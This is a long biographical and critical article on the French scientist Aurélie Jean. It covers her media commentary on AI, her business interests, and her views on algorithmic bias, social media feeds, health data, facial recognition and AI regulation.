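# Aurélie Jean's commentary on AI in Le Point and other French media

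## Who is Aurélie Jean, and where has the commentary appeared?

Aurélie Jean (born 1982) is a French computational scientist, company founder and writer who explains algorithms and artificial intelligence to general readers. Around 2020 she wrote on science and technology for *Le Point*, a French weekly news magazine, and she has since written columns for the dailies *Les Echos* and *Le Figaro*. She has also published several books on algorithms. She runs two companies, one advising clients on algorithms and data and the other applying AI to women's health, and sits on the board of the cosmetics group L'Oréal.

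### Career

Jean's grandparents brought her up. In *Transcription OTW* (2026), the transcript of an interview for BNP Paribas Personal Finance, the bank's consumer credit arm, she says her wish to do research began in their kitchen, where at seven she heard a morning radio programme about scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). She studied mathematics and physics, then mechanics at the École normale supérieure Paris-Saclay, and earned a doctorate at the École des Mines in Paris.

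In her doctorate, Jean tried to predict how elastic a rubber would be from the way the manufacturer mixed it. Syntec Numérique's *De l'autre côté de la machine* (2020), a trade association's note on her first book, quotes the thesis title, which concerns an elastomer (a rubber-like material) filled with carbon-black nanoparticles. L'Oréal's *2025 Universal Registration Document*, the company's annual filing, lists the tyre maker Michelin first among her employers.

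Jean's method matters more to her later commentary than the rubber she studied with it. She explains the method in *Membres d'honneur 2020* (Jean, 2020), a statement she wrote on becoming an honorary member of the French computing society. It consists of describing a phenomenon with a mathematical model, translating the model into an algorithm, and writing the algorithm as computer code. Running the code simulates the phenomenon, which helps where experiments are slow or impossible. Very little in that procedure is specific to rubber, and Jean soon applied it in another field. Jobs were scarce in the United States after the financial crisis, and in 2009 she found one with a partly medical team that wanted a model of heart muscle growing in the laboratory.

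She stayed in medical research for seven years, at Pennsylvania State University until 2011 and at MIT until 2016, studying heart tissue and how blows to the head affect the brain. In Numeum's *Aurélie Jean, expert interview* (2017), she says that she and two MIT colleagues wrote a program for problems in the mechanics of materials, and that a US Army research laboratory was using it. According to *Aurélie Jean*, a profile by Oxford's Saïd Business School, she then spent two years from 2016 in New York as a senior software developer at Bloomberg, the financial data company. She also founded In Silico Veritas, a consulting and software development company, in 2016.

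The breast cancer company is harder to date. Jean says in the 2026 interview that the work began in 2020 as an independent research project and led to INFRA, the start-up she now chairs. According to the Oxford profile, she co-founded a breast cancer start-up called DPEEX in 2021. L'Oréal's *2024 universal registration document* dates INFRA's founding to 2023, and The Org's *Aurélie Jean*, a 2025 entry on a site that publishes company organisation charts, lists her in post at INFRA from April 2024. INFRA may have taken over from DPEEX, since they share the same purpose, but none of these documents connects the two names.

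INFRA's software looks for faint signs of cancer in an ordinary mammogram before anything is visible to the eye. Jean says that a tumour a radiologist can see on a mammogram has already been developing for two to five years. A second product uses the same image to estimate a woman's risk of heart disease.

### Algorithm, machine learning and algorithmic bias

Three terms recur in everything Jean writes for the public, and all of them apply to her own work.

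An algorithm is a defined sequence of steps, usually run by a computer, that turns inputs into a result. A phone's route planner, for example, takes a starting point, a destination and a map with a travel time for every stretch of road. It works outwards from the start, recording the quickest way found so far to each junction, until it has found the quickest way to the destination, and then displays that route. *Algorithmes* (2017), a set of lecture slides by the computer scientist Claire Mathieu, stresses that an algorithm solves a problem by breaking it into basic pieces that are easy to handle. Mathieu's example of matching kidneys to patients shows that the problem need not look mathematical at first, though somebody has to model it before an algorithm can solve it.

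Machine learning means building a program by fitting it to examples instead of writing every rule by hand. For instance, nobody could list every phrase that junk mail might contain, so developers of a spam filter collect messages that people have already marked as junk or genuine. They then choose a formula that scores each message by adding up a weight for each word, and a computer adjusts the weights until the scores separate the two groups with as few mistakes as possible. In the BNP Paribas Personal Finance interview, Jean describes the same procedure more generally, as taking a type of algorithm and finding its parameters (the adjustable numbers, like the word weights) by an optimisation calculation over the training data. She says large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can have several trillion parameters.

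Algorithmic bias is a systematic error that treats some people or cases worse than others, arising from the data, the design or the use of a system. Jean points out that researchers long studied the symptoms of heart attack in men, so doctors looked for pain in the chest and left arm and missed attacks in women, who had jaw pain and nausea. She draws the contrast too sharply, since chest pain is also the most common symptom in women, and the other symptoms more often occur alongside it. Her example is about doctors, but software can reproduce the same bias. Suppose a hospital fits a program to its old records to decide which patients need urgent tests. The women whose heart attacks the doctors missed appear in those records as patients without heart trouble, so the program will learn to pass over similar women, even though nobody wrote a rule about sex.

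### Le Point and the other outlets

Jean began writing about computing for the public while still a postdoctoral researcher, according to the 2020 statement. In the 2017 interview, she said she wanted to "democratize coding" and hoped that people would one day know how to code as they know a second language. *Forbes France* named her one of the forty most influential Frenchwomen of 2019, according to *La femme et la machine. Aurélie Jean au pays des algorithmes*, an article on her first book by the literary scholar Mistreanu.

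By then, or very soon after, she was writing for *Le Point*. The Women's Forum's *Aurelie Jean*, a speaker biography from 2020, calls her a "science editorial contributor" for *Le Point*, *Elle International* and the national radio station Europe 1. The Saïd Business School profile lists *Le Point*, *Elle International* and the business newspaper *Les Echos*, but not Europe 1. That profile is undated but probably belongs to 2021, because it includes the company of that year but not Jean's book *Les algorithmes font-ils la loi?*, published that October. In 2025 The Org credited her with columns in *Les Echos* and *Le Figaro* but did not mention *Le Point*.

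The column may well have ended by 2025, but its absence from a short biography is weak evidence of that. Such biographies are selective, and old ones get copied. The Org's entry appears on its page for *Les Echos*, where one would expect that newspaper to come first. IMS Luxembourg's *Aurélie Jean*, a conference biography from 2024, mentions only "several media" and names none.

Jean was writing for *Le Point* by 2020 and probably continued into 2021. None of the biographies gives the column's first or last date, its frequency or a standing title. The fullest description is in Witta's worksheet for learners of French, *Intelligence artificielle, où en est-on ?*, which describes Jean as writing a column on science and technology in the weekly. But Witta took that wording from Wikipedia, so it adds little independent support. The titles and dates of individual columns are equally uncertain.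 Anyone describing Jean's views has to rely on her books, interviews and essays, and cannot assume that the column made the same arguments.

*Le Point* is a general-interest news weekly, founded in 1972 and usually placed on the liberal centre-right. Its website menu, as shown above an article on the primatologist Jane Goodall (Le Point, 2024), includes politics, international news, debate, the economy, culture and style. It has no heading for computing, so a columnist on algorithms there writes for people who came to read about other subjects. Other writers at the magazine also covered AI. An archived opinion piece in Le Point (2023) links to a June 2023 report by the journalist Emmanuel Berretta on Europe's plans to regulate the technology.

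The column's readership is unknown. Print circulation figures for the weekly, even for the right years, would not give the total, because the website has its own readers.

Jean's broadcast appearances are less well documented than her print work. The Europe 1 work has no programme title or dates attached to it. On television, she was the guest of the interview programme *Internationales*, and Witta built the worksheet around that broadcast. The questions for students show that the conversation covered the use of AI in Chinese courts, Europe's place in AI research and Jean's reasons for leaving for the United States. The worksheet gives no broadcast date, but teachers were using it by the spring of 2021. The French embassy in Washington released FrancoFiles' *Aurélie Jean* (2023), a 36-minute podcast episode, on 9 March 2023. Because it is an embassy podcast, it is little evidence of her presence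 on French radio.

Some of the material with the clearest dates comes from outside her columns. De Maupeou (2021) interviewed Jean for the weekly *La Vie* on 8 October 2021 about her new book on algorithms and the law. Project Syndicate's *Aurélie Jean*, her author page at an international service that distributes opinion pieces to newspapers, lists three essays, all co-written. The first, from 17 April 2019, is about accountability for the algorithms in self-driving cars. The second, from April 2020, is about the power of large technology companies over information. The third, written with the financier Bertrand Badré and published in September 2020, is about public trust in science and financial institutions. Horizons' *l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a special issue on AI from the political party of the former prime minister Édouard Philippe, lists Jean at the front as one of eighteen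 people, along with the economist Philippe Aghion and several politicians.

### Business interests

In the 2026 interview, Jean advises people who hear about AI in the media to pay attention to the speaker's intentions and motives. This sensible advice also applies to Jean herself, because she earns a living in the field.

Jean's oldest business interest, which overlaps with all her known press work, is In Silico Veritas, a consultancy that sells advice and software development on algorithms and data. She is its chief executive and chair. Around 2020 she also advised Boston Consulting Group and a smaller consultancy, Altermind. Consultants like her gain when companies adopt algorithms and when new rules require companies to examine the ones they already use. Her consulting therefore gives her no clear financial reason to support or oppose regulation, but it does give her one to present algorithms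 as something firms should keep using with expert help.

INFRA bears more directly on Jean's commentary about access to health data. Its products depend on mammograms, and machine learning on medical images needs large collections of them. Jean is the company's chair and chief AI officer, and the company stands to benefit from such access. Her work there also gives her first-hand knowledge of the question. Her concern for women's health is partly personal, as she had recently lost her grandmother to a second breast cancer when the project began.

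L'Oréal confirms that Jean was appointed to its board at the general meeting of 29 April 2025. The board proposed her for her expertise in digital technology, particularly AI. L'Oréal's *Board of Directors* (2026) lists her among the eighteen members as of 24 April 2026, with a term that runs to 2029 and no committee post. She holds 125 shares. The company classes her as an independent director under the French corporate governance code. This classification concerns her ties to L'Oréal and its owners, not whether she is a disinterested commentator on industries in which L'Oréal operates.

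Some of Jean's other posts are relevant to particular topics she comments on. The 2025 filing lists her on the supervisory board of Arte France, the French arm of the Franco-German cultural broadcaster, and on an advisory council of the financial group Edmond de Rothschild. Until 2023 she also sat on the supervisory board of Navya, a French maker of driverless shuttles. That position would be relevant to the 2019 essay on self-driving cars if she held it at the time, but the filing gives only the year she left. Bologna Business School's *Aurelie Jean* also describes her as an investor in several French and American companies, without naming them.

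The L'Oréal appointment came about four years after the last biography that places Jean at *Le Point*, so it could have influenced her recent columns in *Les Echos* and *Le Figaro* but probably not the earlier ones. The consultancy existed throughout this period, but it is not known whether *Le Point* disclosed the consultancy alongside her column.

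## How does Jean explain AI to people without technical training?

Jean explains AI by describing how people build it, and argues that people must therefore answer for what it does. She first made this case in *De l'autre côté de la machine* (2019), whose title means "On the other side of the machine". Her later book *Les algorithmes font-ils la loi ?* (2021) asks whether algorithms now lay down the law. She has repeated and adjusted her explanation in interviews, most recently in January 2026. Her columns in *Le Point* may have explained AI differently.

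### A memoir that teaches

The 2019 book is both a memoir and an introduction to computing. Jean began it at 36, after the philosopher Gaspard Koenig suggested the idea. Mistreanu, who studied it as literature, reads it as the story of an education that the reader shares with the author.

Jean starts her explanations with what she once did not know. She says that she could not work her first computer, in 2000, and that she thought the word "algorithm" was Greek until she learned that it is a Latin form of the name of al-Khwarizmi, a ninth-century Persian mathematician. Readers who don't know these things see that a scientist once didn't either, and they learn each one when she does in the story. Mistreanu thinks Jean may have exaggerated some of her mistakes for this purpose.

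The main image also comes from her life. The title echoes the French title of Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, and Jean uses the looking-glass to explain computer simulation. On one side is the real rubber from her doctorate, whose structure is too fine to study easily, and on the other is a computer model of it. The image works well for simulation but less well for the algorithms most readers encounter, which affect them directly by choosing their news or assessing their loan applications.

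Jean also holds other people to her standard of explanation. When Mark Zuckerberg answered questions about Facebook in the US Congress, she was struck by how little he tried to see the matter as an ordinary user would, as if he talked only to developers and scientists all day. According to Mistreanu, annoyance at uninformed talk about AI was one of Jean's reasons for writing. Mistreanu's evidence is the book's text, so Mistreanu can explain how Jean teaches in it but not whether readers learned much from it.

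### Dogs, sadness and the word "intelligence"

In the later interviews, Jean uses short examples in place of the memoir. Speaking to Édouard Philippe for Horizons in March 2025, she asked how a program could detect whether a photograph contains a dog. A programmer might try writing rules about the texture of fur and the shape of the body, but those rules would confuse dogs with cats, wolves, foxes and even people. Machine learning works because the program learns from millions of photographs already marked as containing a dog or not, so nobody has to define what a dog looks like.

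The same example shows why such programs are hard to understand afterwards, since there is no written rule to look up. Jean had told de Maupeou in 2021 that the logic of a learning algorithm comes from its training. People cannot fully explain that logic, she said, though their methods for extracting it are improving.

In the BNP Paribas Personal Finance interview, Jean follows an example about dogs with one about sadness. Developers can train a program on millions of photographs of people who are sad or not sad, and it will then identify sad faces without understanding the emotion.

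Jean is wary of the vocabulary of AI. In 2019 she warned that everyone, scientists included, says that algorithms "learn", "decide" or "listen to us". She called these words false friends because they make the subject easier to follow but also lead people to think of programs as independent beings that could bear responsibility. In 2026 she extended the warning to the word "intelligence". She said that the researchers who coined "artificial intelligence", in a 1955 funding proposal for a conference at Dartmouth College, meant only the analytical ability that IQ tests measure. Psychologists later described emotional, creative and practical intelligence as well. Her account is a little unfair, since the proposal listed creativity among its topics.

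Jean offers her audience two rules of thumb. The first is that people should not use a word they could not explain to a neighbour. The second is that if they cannot restate what a speaker said, the speaker has asserted something without explaining it. The first rule is useful, but the second is less reliable, because a simple falsehood is easy to restate and a good explanation of a hard subject may not be.

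Jean's definition of AI has hardly changed over the years. She describes it as modelling and simulating a phenomenon on a computer to answer a question, solve a problem or carry out a task. The topics she discusses alongside it have changed more. In 2019 she mainly corrected ideas taken from films about robots, but by 2026 she spent much more time on energy use, the owners of AI systems and what states should do.

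### From fear to responsibility

Jean's main argument appears most compactly in The Agility Effect's *Algorithms are neither good nor bad, they're what we make them*, an interview from April 2022. With the conclusion she draws elsewhere about citizens, it has five steps:

1. People fear algorithms because algorithms are intangible and yet everywhere.
2. An algorithm is neither good nor bad in itself.
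3. People design, train and use every algorithm.
4. People are therefore responsible for what algorithms do.
5. Citizens should therefore understand how algorithms work.

Jean links the fear of AI partly to daily life. Algorithms contribute to medical diagnoses, credit decisions in the United States and the choice of a partner, often without people noticing. Garbled accounts of discrimination scandals then reach the public, and some people reject the whole subject. In 2019 Jean traced the fear to lack of understanding and to fiction such as *Terminator* and *The Matrix*. More recently she has blamed the people who talk about AI more. She told Philippe that intellectuals are panicking because AI is the first innovation to disturb white-collar work, and in 2026 she added that predictions of an apocalypse attract attention.

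But some people who understand AI very well are afraid of it. Jean told Philippe that hardly any AI scientists had signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. They may be wrong about the danger, but they know how AI works. Jean also described the letter as asking for a halt to AI research and development, when it asked only for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Her practical objection, that nobody could check whether developers had stopped, is much stronger.

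She is also surer about the distant future than her own advice justifies. She recommends listening to people who admit they do not know, and says nobody can predict AI's effect on work in thirty years because nobody knows which technologies will appear next year. The same reasoning should make her uncertain about whether AI will exterminate humanity, yet she says flatly that it will not.

Jean wrote in 2020 that a wider knowledge of computing gives citizens freedom in the face of technology, but citizens might understand algorithms perfectly and still have no say in them. De Maupeou asked her the following year whether the challenge was not mainly political. Jean replied that even a basic understanding lets people see what algorithms are really good for, away from dystopian stories. This is true but does not answer the question. Her 2026 position is more complete. She says users share the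 responsibility, since anyone can misuse a well-designed tool, but only decisions by states can have an effect on a global scale. On that view, understanding AI probably matters at least as much for voting as for using it.

### Bias without a biased programmer

In the 2019 book, Jean explains algorithmic bias mostly by describing how developers build their own knowledge, outlook and prejudices into their programs, often without noticing. Mistreanu points out that Jean does something similar. Jean complains that her first university course on the history of computing mentioned no women, but when she brings up the women who programmed ENIAC, an early American computer, she names none of them and says there were five instead of six.

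Jean gave de Maupeou an example that shows why the developers' prejudices cannot be the whole explanation. In September 2021 Facebook faced criticism because its software had asked users who had watched videos of black people whether they wanted to keep seeing "videos about primates". Jean counts such errors among what she calls the collateral damage of algorithms designed to be useful to as many people as possible.

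This can happen without a racist programmer. Suppose a company trains a program to label videos, and few of the training examples show black people. The program is then more likely to mislabel videos of them. If few of the test videos show black people either, the overall score will still look excellent, because these errors make up a tiny share of the total. The company will find the fault only if somebody measures the results for each group separately. This may not be exactly what went wrong at Facebook, but such errors often arise this way.

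Jean proposes testing algorithms before anyone uses them, as manufacturers do with medicines. Testing fits the example better than asking developers to examine their consciences. According to Syntec Numérique, she argues in the 2019 book that biases are inevitable, and that they are the best thing that can happen to a scientist who knows how to recognise them. A researcher can learn from such an error, but it did not help the people the software insulted. By 2026 her main example of bias was missed heart attacks in women, a problem that began in medical research rather than in software.

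### Is AI just a tool?

The phrase "neither good nor bad" has drawn much criticism in France, though not of Jean in particular. Carbou (2025), in *En finir avec la neutralité de l'IA*, takes the usual comparison with a knife, which can cut a potato or threaten somebody, and replies that even a knife has effects before anyone uses it, since people had to mine the ore and forge the blade. Nobody would call a technology neutral if it needed human sacrifices to run, however kindly its users behaved. AI needs mines, factories, a lot of electricity and a heavy concentration of capital. Design also matters. Twitter made people write short messages, which encouraged sarcasm and slogans whatever users intended.

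The argument that is harder for Jean to answer concerns people who do not use AI. In the June 2025 article *ChatGPT, c'est juste un outil !*, Lefebvre imagines a teacher who allows ChatGPT for an assignment with a tight deadline, which puts a pupil who prefers to work without it at a disadvantage. In an office, once most employees write their reports with AI, everyone is expected to work at the faster pace. Lefebvre compares this to the car. Roads and suburbs were built around it until many people could not manage without one, and asking whether each driver uses the car well misses most of what it changed. Lefebvre thanks Carbou for discussions and suggestions, so the two articles are not fully independent.

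Both writers criticise a common claim, and no critic who challenges Jean by name has been found. She could accept much of what they write. Philippe quotes her as saying that what counts is *ce qu'on en fait*, which in French can mean either what people turn AI into or what they do with it. Her examples cover both. She told him that when a social network harms democracy, the owner who chose to build its AI that way is responsible. She listed AI's environmental impact and "digital labour", the often badly paid work of labelling and filtering data, among its present dangers. In *Chapitre VI. Une nouvelle ère algorithmique*, Jean (2024) cites the same *Time* investigation of Kenyan workers that Lefebvre does.

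Jean goes further in the BNP Paribas interview, where she says that recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose what each user sees, favour posed pictures of faces. She thinks this feeds narcissism, and that life on these networks may leave people less patient and tolerant offline. Users presumably don't intend this, so Jean is describing a technology that changes people whatever their intentions, as the critics say she should expect. Her best reply to them is that none of this is inevitable, because people could develop these algorithms differently.

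The reply works, but it weakens the claim "neither good nor bad". That may be true of algorithms in general, as a branch of mathematics, but it is not true of a system whose owners built it to hold people's attention, because that system can do harm before any user has made a choice. Lefebvre's pupil also complicates Jean's claim that "we" will decide what AI becomes. The pupil decides very little, so "we" has to mean governments, companies and schools. Jean is close to saying this in 2026, although much of her advice is still about individual habits, such as keeping a phone for at least four years.

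Lefebvre and Jean agree about predictions of apocalypse, which Lefebvre sees as a way for technology bosses to keep control of AI. But Lefebvre is just as suspicious of reassurance, and calls it *rassurisme*.

### Responsibility and prediction

Jean wrote in 2019 that an algorithm, even one that learns, does only what people programmed it to do. The Facebook case makes this hard to accept without qualification, since presumably no programmer there wrote a rule linking black people with primates.

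In one sense, Jean is right even here, because the computer carried out only the calculations that the program's parameters specified. But a learning program gets its parameters from training, and no developer chooses them one by one or could find an insult by reading through them. Such a program can do something that nobody, in the ordinary sense of the word, programmed it to do.

Facebook was still responsible. It had released the software to its users, and it could have checked the results for videos of black people first, even without foreseeing this particular error.

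A company can be responsible for a system it cannot predict, provided it can test the system, monitor it and switch it off. Jean's comparison with medicines relies on this idea. Manufacturers test a drug because they cannot work out all its side effects in advance, and they are still responsible for the ones they miss. Her conclusion about responsibility is sound, but her comments to de Maupeou on training and testing support it better than the sentence from 2019.

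### Will strong AI ever exist?

Syntec Numérique's review paraphrases the 2019 book as saying that "strong" AI, meaning robots with consciousness, feelings and emotions, will never really exist. The closest statement in Jean's own words, that an algorithm has no consciousness, no autonomy and no magic powers, is in the present tense. Mistreanu paraphrases another passage as saying that AI is, and will remain, essentially different from human intelligence. This is a weaker claim, since a machine could be conscious and still be very different from a person. Both readers understood the book to be making a claim about the future, so Jean probably meant something of the kind, but only the statement about present algorithms is certainly hers.

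Jean argued in 2026 that AI models are purely statistical. A program can recognise sadness because it was trained on millions of photographs, so its success is no evidence that it feels anything. This is a good point, but it does not show that no statistical system could ever feel anything, and philosophers disagree about whether one could. Some think that a mind depends on how a system processes information, in which case a machine might have one. Others think that consciousness requires a living body. Jean does not argue for either view.

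Claims about what AI can do are easier to settle because results can count against them. In January 2026 Jean described AI models as purely analytical and contrasted them with human intelligence, which she said is also creative, emotional and practical. She also said that the cost of energy and computing was slowing innovation in AI, and that a plateau would not surprise her. If a model proved a theorem by a method new to mathematicians, that would count against the first claim, because everyone would call it creative in a person. A run of rapid improvements would be evidence against a plateau.

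Anyone with the training, or a proof-checking program, could check whether such a proof was correct. But the proof would be the same whether or not the model experienced anything while producing it, so it cannot settle whether the model is conscious. A model's statement that it has feelings is not much better as evidence, because the model learned to write from people who describe theirs. So Jean could be wrong about creativity or the plateau and still be right about consciousness.

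## What has Jean said about platforms, health data, facial recognition and AI companies?

Jean wants states to regulate algorithms, but she opposes blanket bans and any slowdown in development. No *Le Point* column on these four subjects was found. This section relies mainly on three interviews, with de Maupeou in October 2021, Philippe in March 2025 and BNP Paribas Personal Finance in January 2026.

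### Platforms

Enssib's *Les algorithmes des plateformes*, a text from the French national school for librarians, separates two main kinds of program on social networks. Moderation algorithms look for posts that break the law or the platform's own rules. Recommendation algorithms choose and order what each user sees, and Jean talks mostly about these. A typical one works in four steps:

1. It gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some that similar users liked.
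2. For each post, it estimates how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, share it or keep watching.
3. It combines these estimates into a score and puts the highest scores at the top.
4. It records what the user actually does, and the platform uses the record to improve the next estimates.

The company's main choice comes in the third step. Suppose it counts a reply as worth ten likes. A holiday photograph with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply scores 0.15. An irritating political post with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply scores 0.34, so it goes first, although the user is less likely to like it. These numbers are invented, but a feed can favour quarrels in this way without anyone writing a rule to do so.

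Jean told de Maupeou that suggesting the content most relevant to a user's searches seemed intelligent to her, but she objected to bubbles, which form when the program puts a user in a category and shows them only what others in that category like. She said engineers know how to prevent bubbles, but the networks' business model relies on them, so regulation is needed here. She did not say what the rules should require.

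By 2026 she had extended the idea to friendship and love, the subject of her book *Le code a changé* (2024). She told BNP Paribas Personal Finance that people mix less across class, religion and ethnic origin on social networks and dating apps than elsewhere, though she gave no figures. She also borrowed the American researcher danah boyd's idea that people behave politely in the street because they watch one another, but become aggressive online because nobody is really watching. Yet a comment on a popular account has far more witnesses than a remark in the street, so perhaps the difference is that the person commenting cannot see their faces.

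An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, offers a partial test of Jean's ideas. Zhuravskaya (2026) described it in *Oui, les algorithmes des réseaux sociaux influencent durablement nos opinions politiques*, published in *Le Monde* on 26 February. She and three colleagues ran it in the summer of 2023 without the company's cooperation. At the time, X users could choose between a feed ordered by the algorithm and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of the two feeds and paid them to use it for seven weeks. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the sample was 4,965 active users in the United States, who answered surveys before and after. A browser extension recorded what appeared in their feeds.

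Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) published the results in *Nature* as *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. People who switched the other way hardly changed their views. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off.

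That asymmetry changes how to read an earlier experiment that researchers ran with Meta during the 2020 US election. They tested only what happens when the algorithm is switched off, and many people were reassured by the lack of an effect.

The X study supports Jean's view that an owner is responsible for the feed it builds, but it fits her account of bubbles less well. The algorithm showed more conservative posts and pushed traditional news media down, and the average moved to the right. If the feed had only given each camp more of what it already liked, the two camps should have moved apart, with little change in the average.

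The study also does not support her suggestion that the networks make people less tolerant of disagreement. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a later modelling paper, notes that neither switch affected affective polarisation (hostility towards the other political side). However, seven weeks may be too short to see such a change. Party loyalty did not change either, and the University of St.Gallen says that this too may need more time.

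The modelling paper offers some support for the mechanism Jean described in 2021. In its simulated chronological feed, users' engagement spread more evenly over the prominent accounts they already followed, instead of concentrating on those that similar users favoured.

In 2026 Jean mostly advised individuals. She said people should learn how recommendation works, remember that social networks were not made to inform them, and trust journalistic sources there above any other. This is sensible, but X's algorithm makes it harder to follow by demoting those sources. EU law already requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user, but the evidence from X suggests that switching to one would do little for people who have already followed new accounts. Zhuravskaya wants regulation to end the demotion of traditional media, which is closer to what Jean told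 de Maupeou earlier than to Jean's 2026 advice.

### Health data

Jean told Philippe in the Horizons interview that France may have the most privileged position in the world for AI in health, because its national health insurance system covers everyone and keeps its records centrally in the same format, whereas each American state has its own system. She said no other country has anything like it, which is too strong, since Denmark and Finland have kept national health registers for decades. She wants large European databases, with anonymised records open to researchers and entrepreneurs.

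She did not mention the Health Data Hub, the French public body set up under a 2019 law to give approved projects access to health data. A research team submits a study plan and, if the authorities approve it, analyses the records it needs, without patients' names, on a secure platform.

The dispute over the Hub concerns its choice of Microsoft as host. Opponents point out that American law can oblige a US company to hand over data, even data it stores in Europe. The Hub's defenders replied that no French supplier could offer the same services when the Hub started. In 2020 the health minister promised to move the data within about two years, but Microsoft was still the host in 2025, when the government began seeking a replacement. Jean praises centralisation without mentioning this problem, although centralising the data makes the choice of host more important.

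Jean's own company, INFRA, would gain if it became easier to link data from different places. To train a program that finds early signs of cancer, a developer needs old mammogram images linked to later diagnoses. Insurance records can show that a woman had a mammogram and was later treated for cancer, but they do not contain the image.

She blames the obstacles on a lack of effort more than on the law. When people tell her that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prevents them from using data, she answers that it authorises them to. She calls it a liberal text, written partly so that personal data could move freely between member states. This is true of personal data in general, but the GDPR puts health data in a special category that nobody may use unless a listed exception applies. Each country may also add its own conditions, so a hospital that hesitates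 to use health data may have read the law correctly.

She gives the pandemic as an example of failure, because each country built its own Covid app. Many of the national apps could exchange warnings through an EU system from late 2020, but the French one could not because its designers had chosen a different, centralised method, so the law was indeed not the main obstacle. The EU has since moved towards what Jean wants. Its European Health Data Space regulation, which came into force less than two weeks after she spoke to Philippe, will give researchers and companies a common way to access health records, though most of those provisions apply only from 2029.

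In 2026 Jean shifted her focus from data access to access to the finished tools. Not every French radiology centre has AI software, so patients' access depends on where they live. Jean named cost as the first obstacle and called for France to rethink how it pays for health care, including its health insurance. INFRA sells the kind of software that such funding would pay for, and Jean openly told the interviewer that getting its products into use everywhere was one of the company's battles.

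### Facial recognition

Jean's known position on facial recognition comes from one sentence in the 2021 interview. She told de Maupeou that its use in the street creates a risk of general mass surveillance, but that its use at customs, with biometric passports, is harmless. She was arguing against banning a whole technology when only some of its uses are dangerous.

The two places she mentions involve different tasks. A passport gate performs facial verification, comparing a face with one stored image to confirm a claimed identity. A police camera in the street would perform facial identification, comparing a face with many stored images to find out who the person is.

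*Fonctionnement de la reconnaissance faciale* (2020), a diagram from Quebec's commission on ethics in science and technology (CEST), divides facial recognition into four steps: the system detects a face, extracts its features, compares them with stored data and reports whether they match. Verification and identification both need all four steps. A program that only analyses a face stops after extracting its features. Jean's example of software that detects sadness is this kind of program, although she called it facial recognition.

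The comparison produces a similarity score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the system reports a match. Raising the threshold lets more wanted people pass unnoticed but flags fewer innocent people. AI techniques in general cannot be expected to give 100% reliable answers, according to a Council of Europe report.

If police cameras scan 50,000 passers-by and wrongly flag 0.1% of them, they produce about 50 false alarms. If the crowd includes ten wanted people and the system recognises nine, officers receive about 59 alarms, roughly 85% of which are wrong. A longer watch list also increases the risk of false alarms. If each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, checking against a list of 1,000 faces raises the chance to about 0.1% for each passer-by.

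A passport gate makes only one comparison for each traveller, and an officer can check anyone the machine rejects. Jean's description, "harmless", is fair if the operator deletes the photographs, but keeping them builds up a collection that somebody could later use for identification.

Better software would reduce the false alarms in the street but would not answer Jean's objection, because a camera network that never made a mistake could follow everybody.

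EU law now draws much the same line as she did. Since February 2025 the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned police from using live facial identification in public places. Police may still use it to find certain victims, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in serious crimes, but only if their country has passed a law allowing it. The Act leaves simple verification out of its high-risk category. It also bans software that infers people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, so an employer could not use Jean's sadness detector to monitor staff.

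According to the campaign group La Quadrature du Net, no French statute governs facial recognition, and only a 2012 decree on a police file mentions it. The 2023 law that allowed automated analysis of crowds for the Paris Olympics expressly excluded facial recognition. In a conversation with Jean, Philippe brought up software that spots abnormal behaviour in a crowd and said it already affected people's freedom to come and go. Jean replied by talking about panicking intellectuals and did not return to surveillance.

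### AI companies and regulation

Jean's earliest dated pieces on technology companies are two of her essays for Project Syndicate. "Who Should Decide How Algorithms Decide?" (2019) is about self-driving cars. "Whose Information?" (2020) argues that policymakers who want to rein in the largest technology companies will need a new concept of "digital agency". Jean wrote both with several co-authors, including Mark Esposito, so it is hard to tell which ideas were hers.

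Jean was clearer in the interview with de Maupeou, where she said that self-regulation had failed. In theory, she said, a company that behaved ethically could have won customers from its rivals, but the market had only a few very large companies, and the financial risk of going first was too great for them. Some were therefore turning to governments for rules. She thought they were sincere, and gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who had come to Paris in 2019 to discuss hateful content. She may have been too generous. A company of Facebook's size can afford lawyers and moderators that a small competitor cannot, so it may want rules for reasons that have little to do with ethics.

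Besides tests before release, Jean wanted developers to follow good practice and to calculate, as far as possible, why a learning algorithm gives the results it does. No rule required such calculations at the time, she said. De Maupeou asked whether innovation should slow down so that states could catch up. Jean said no, because France would fall behind and lose the benefits. She expected compulsory testing to take no extra time overall, since developers would avoid the scandals and repairs that follow a bad release. That is plausible for a faulty recruitment program but less certain for a start-up, which pays for the tests immediately and might have avoided a scandal without them.

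Jean found the European Commission's draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, rather "conservative" because it sorted algorithms by level of risk. She did not say whether it would ban the "high-risk" ones, and only warned against banning things on principle. The draft allowed high-risk systems under conditions and reserved its bans for a short, separate list. It also required testing and documentation close to what she was asking for.

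Jean told de Maupeou that she refuses to work on autonomous weapons and once turned down data from animal experiments done without ethical supervision. She also thought it dangerous to predict where crimes will happen or who will commit them, because the predictions may be biased and a judge has no practical way to check them. But she liked DataJust, a French government project to estimate compensation for injuries, as long as a judge made the final decision. The government abandoned the project a few months later.

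In 2026 Jean quoted an article in which she and Erwan Le Noan wrote that norms extinguish creativity while constraints reveal it. This seems at odds with her earlier call for binding rules, but she was talking about energy and money. A duty to test a product could also count as a constraint in her sense, since it leaves developers free to decide how to meet it.

Her comments on catastrophic risk are more combative. She told Philippe that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause had no scientific basis and was about communication, politics and marketing. She asked why the pause should last six months and not a year. Her main criticism was that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as discrimination, which she said the signatories ignore.

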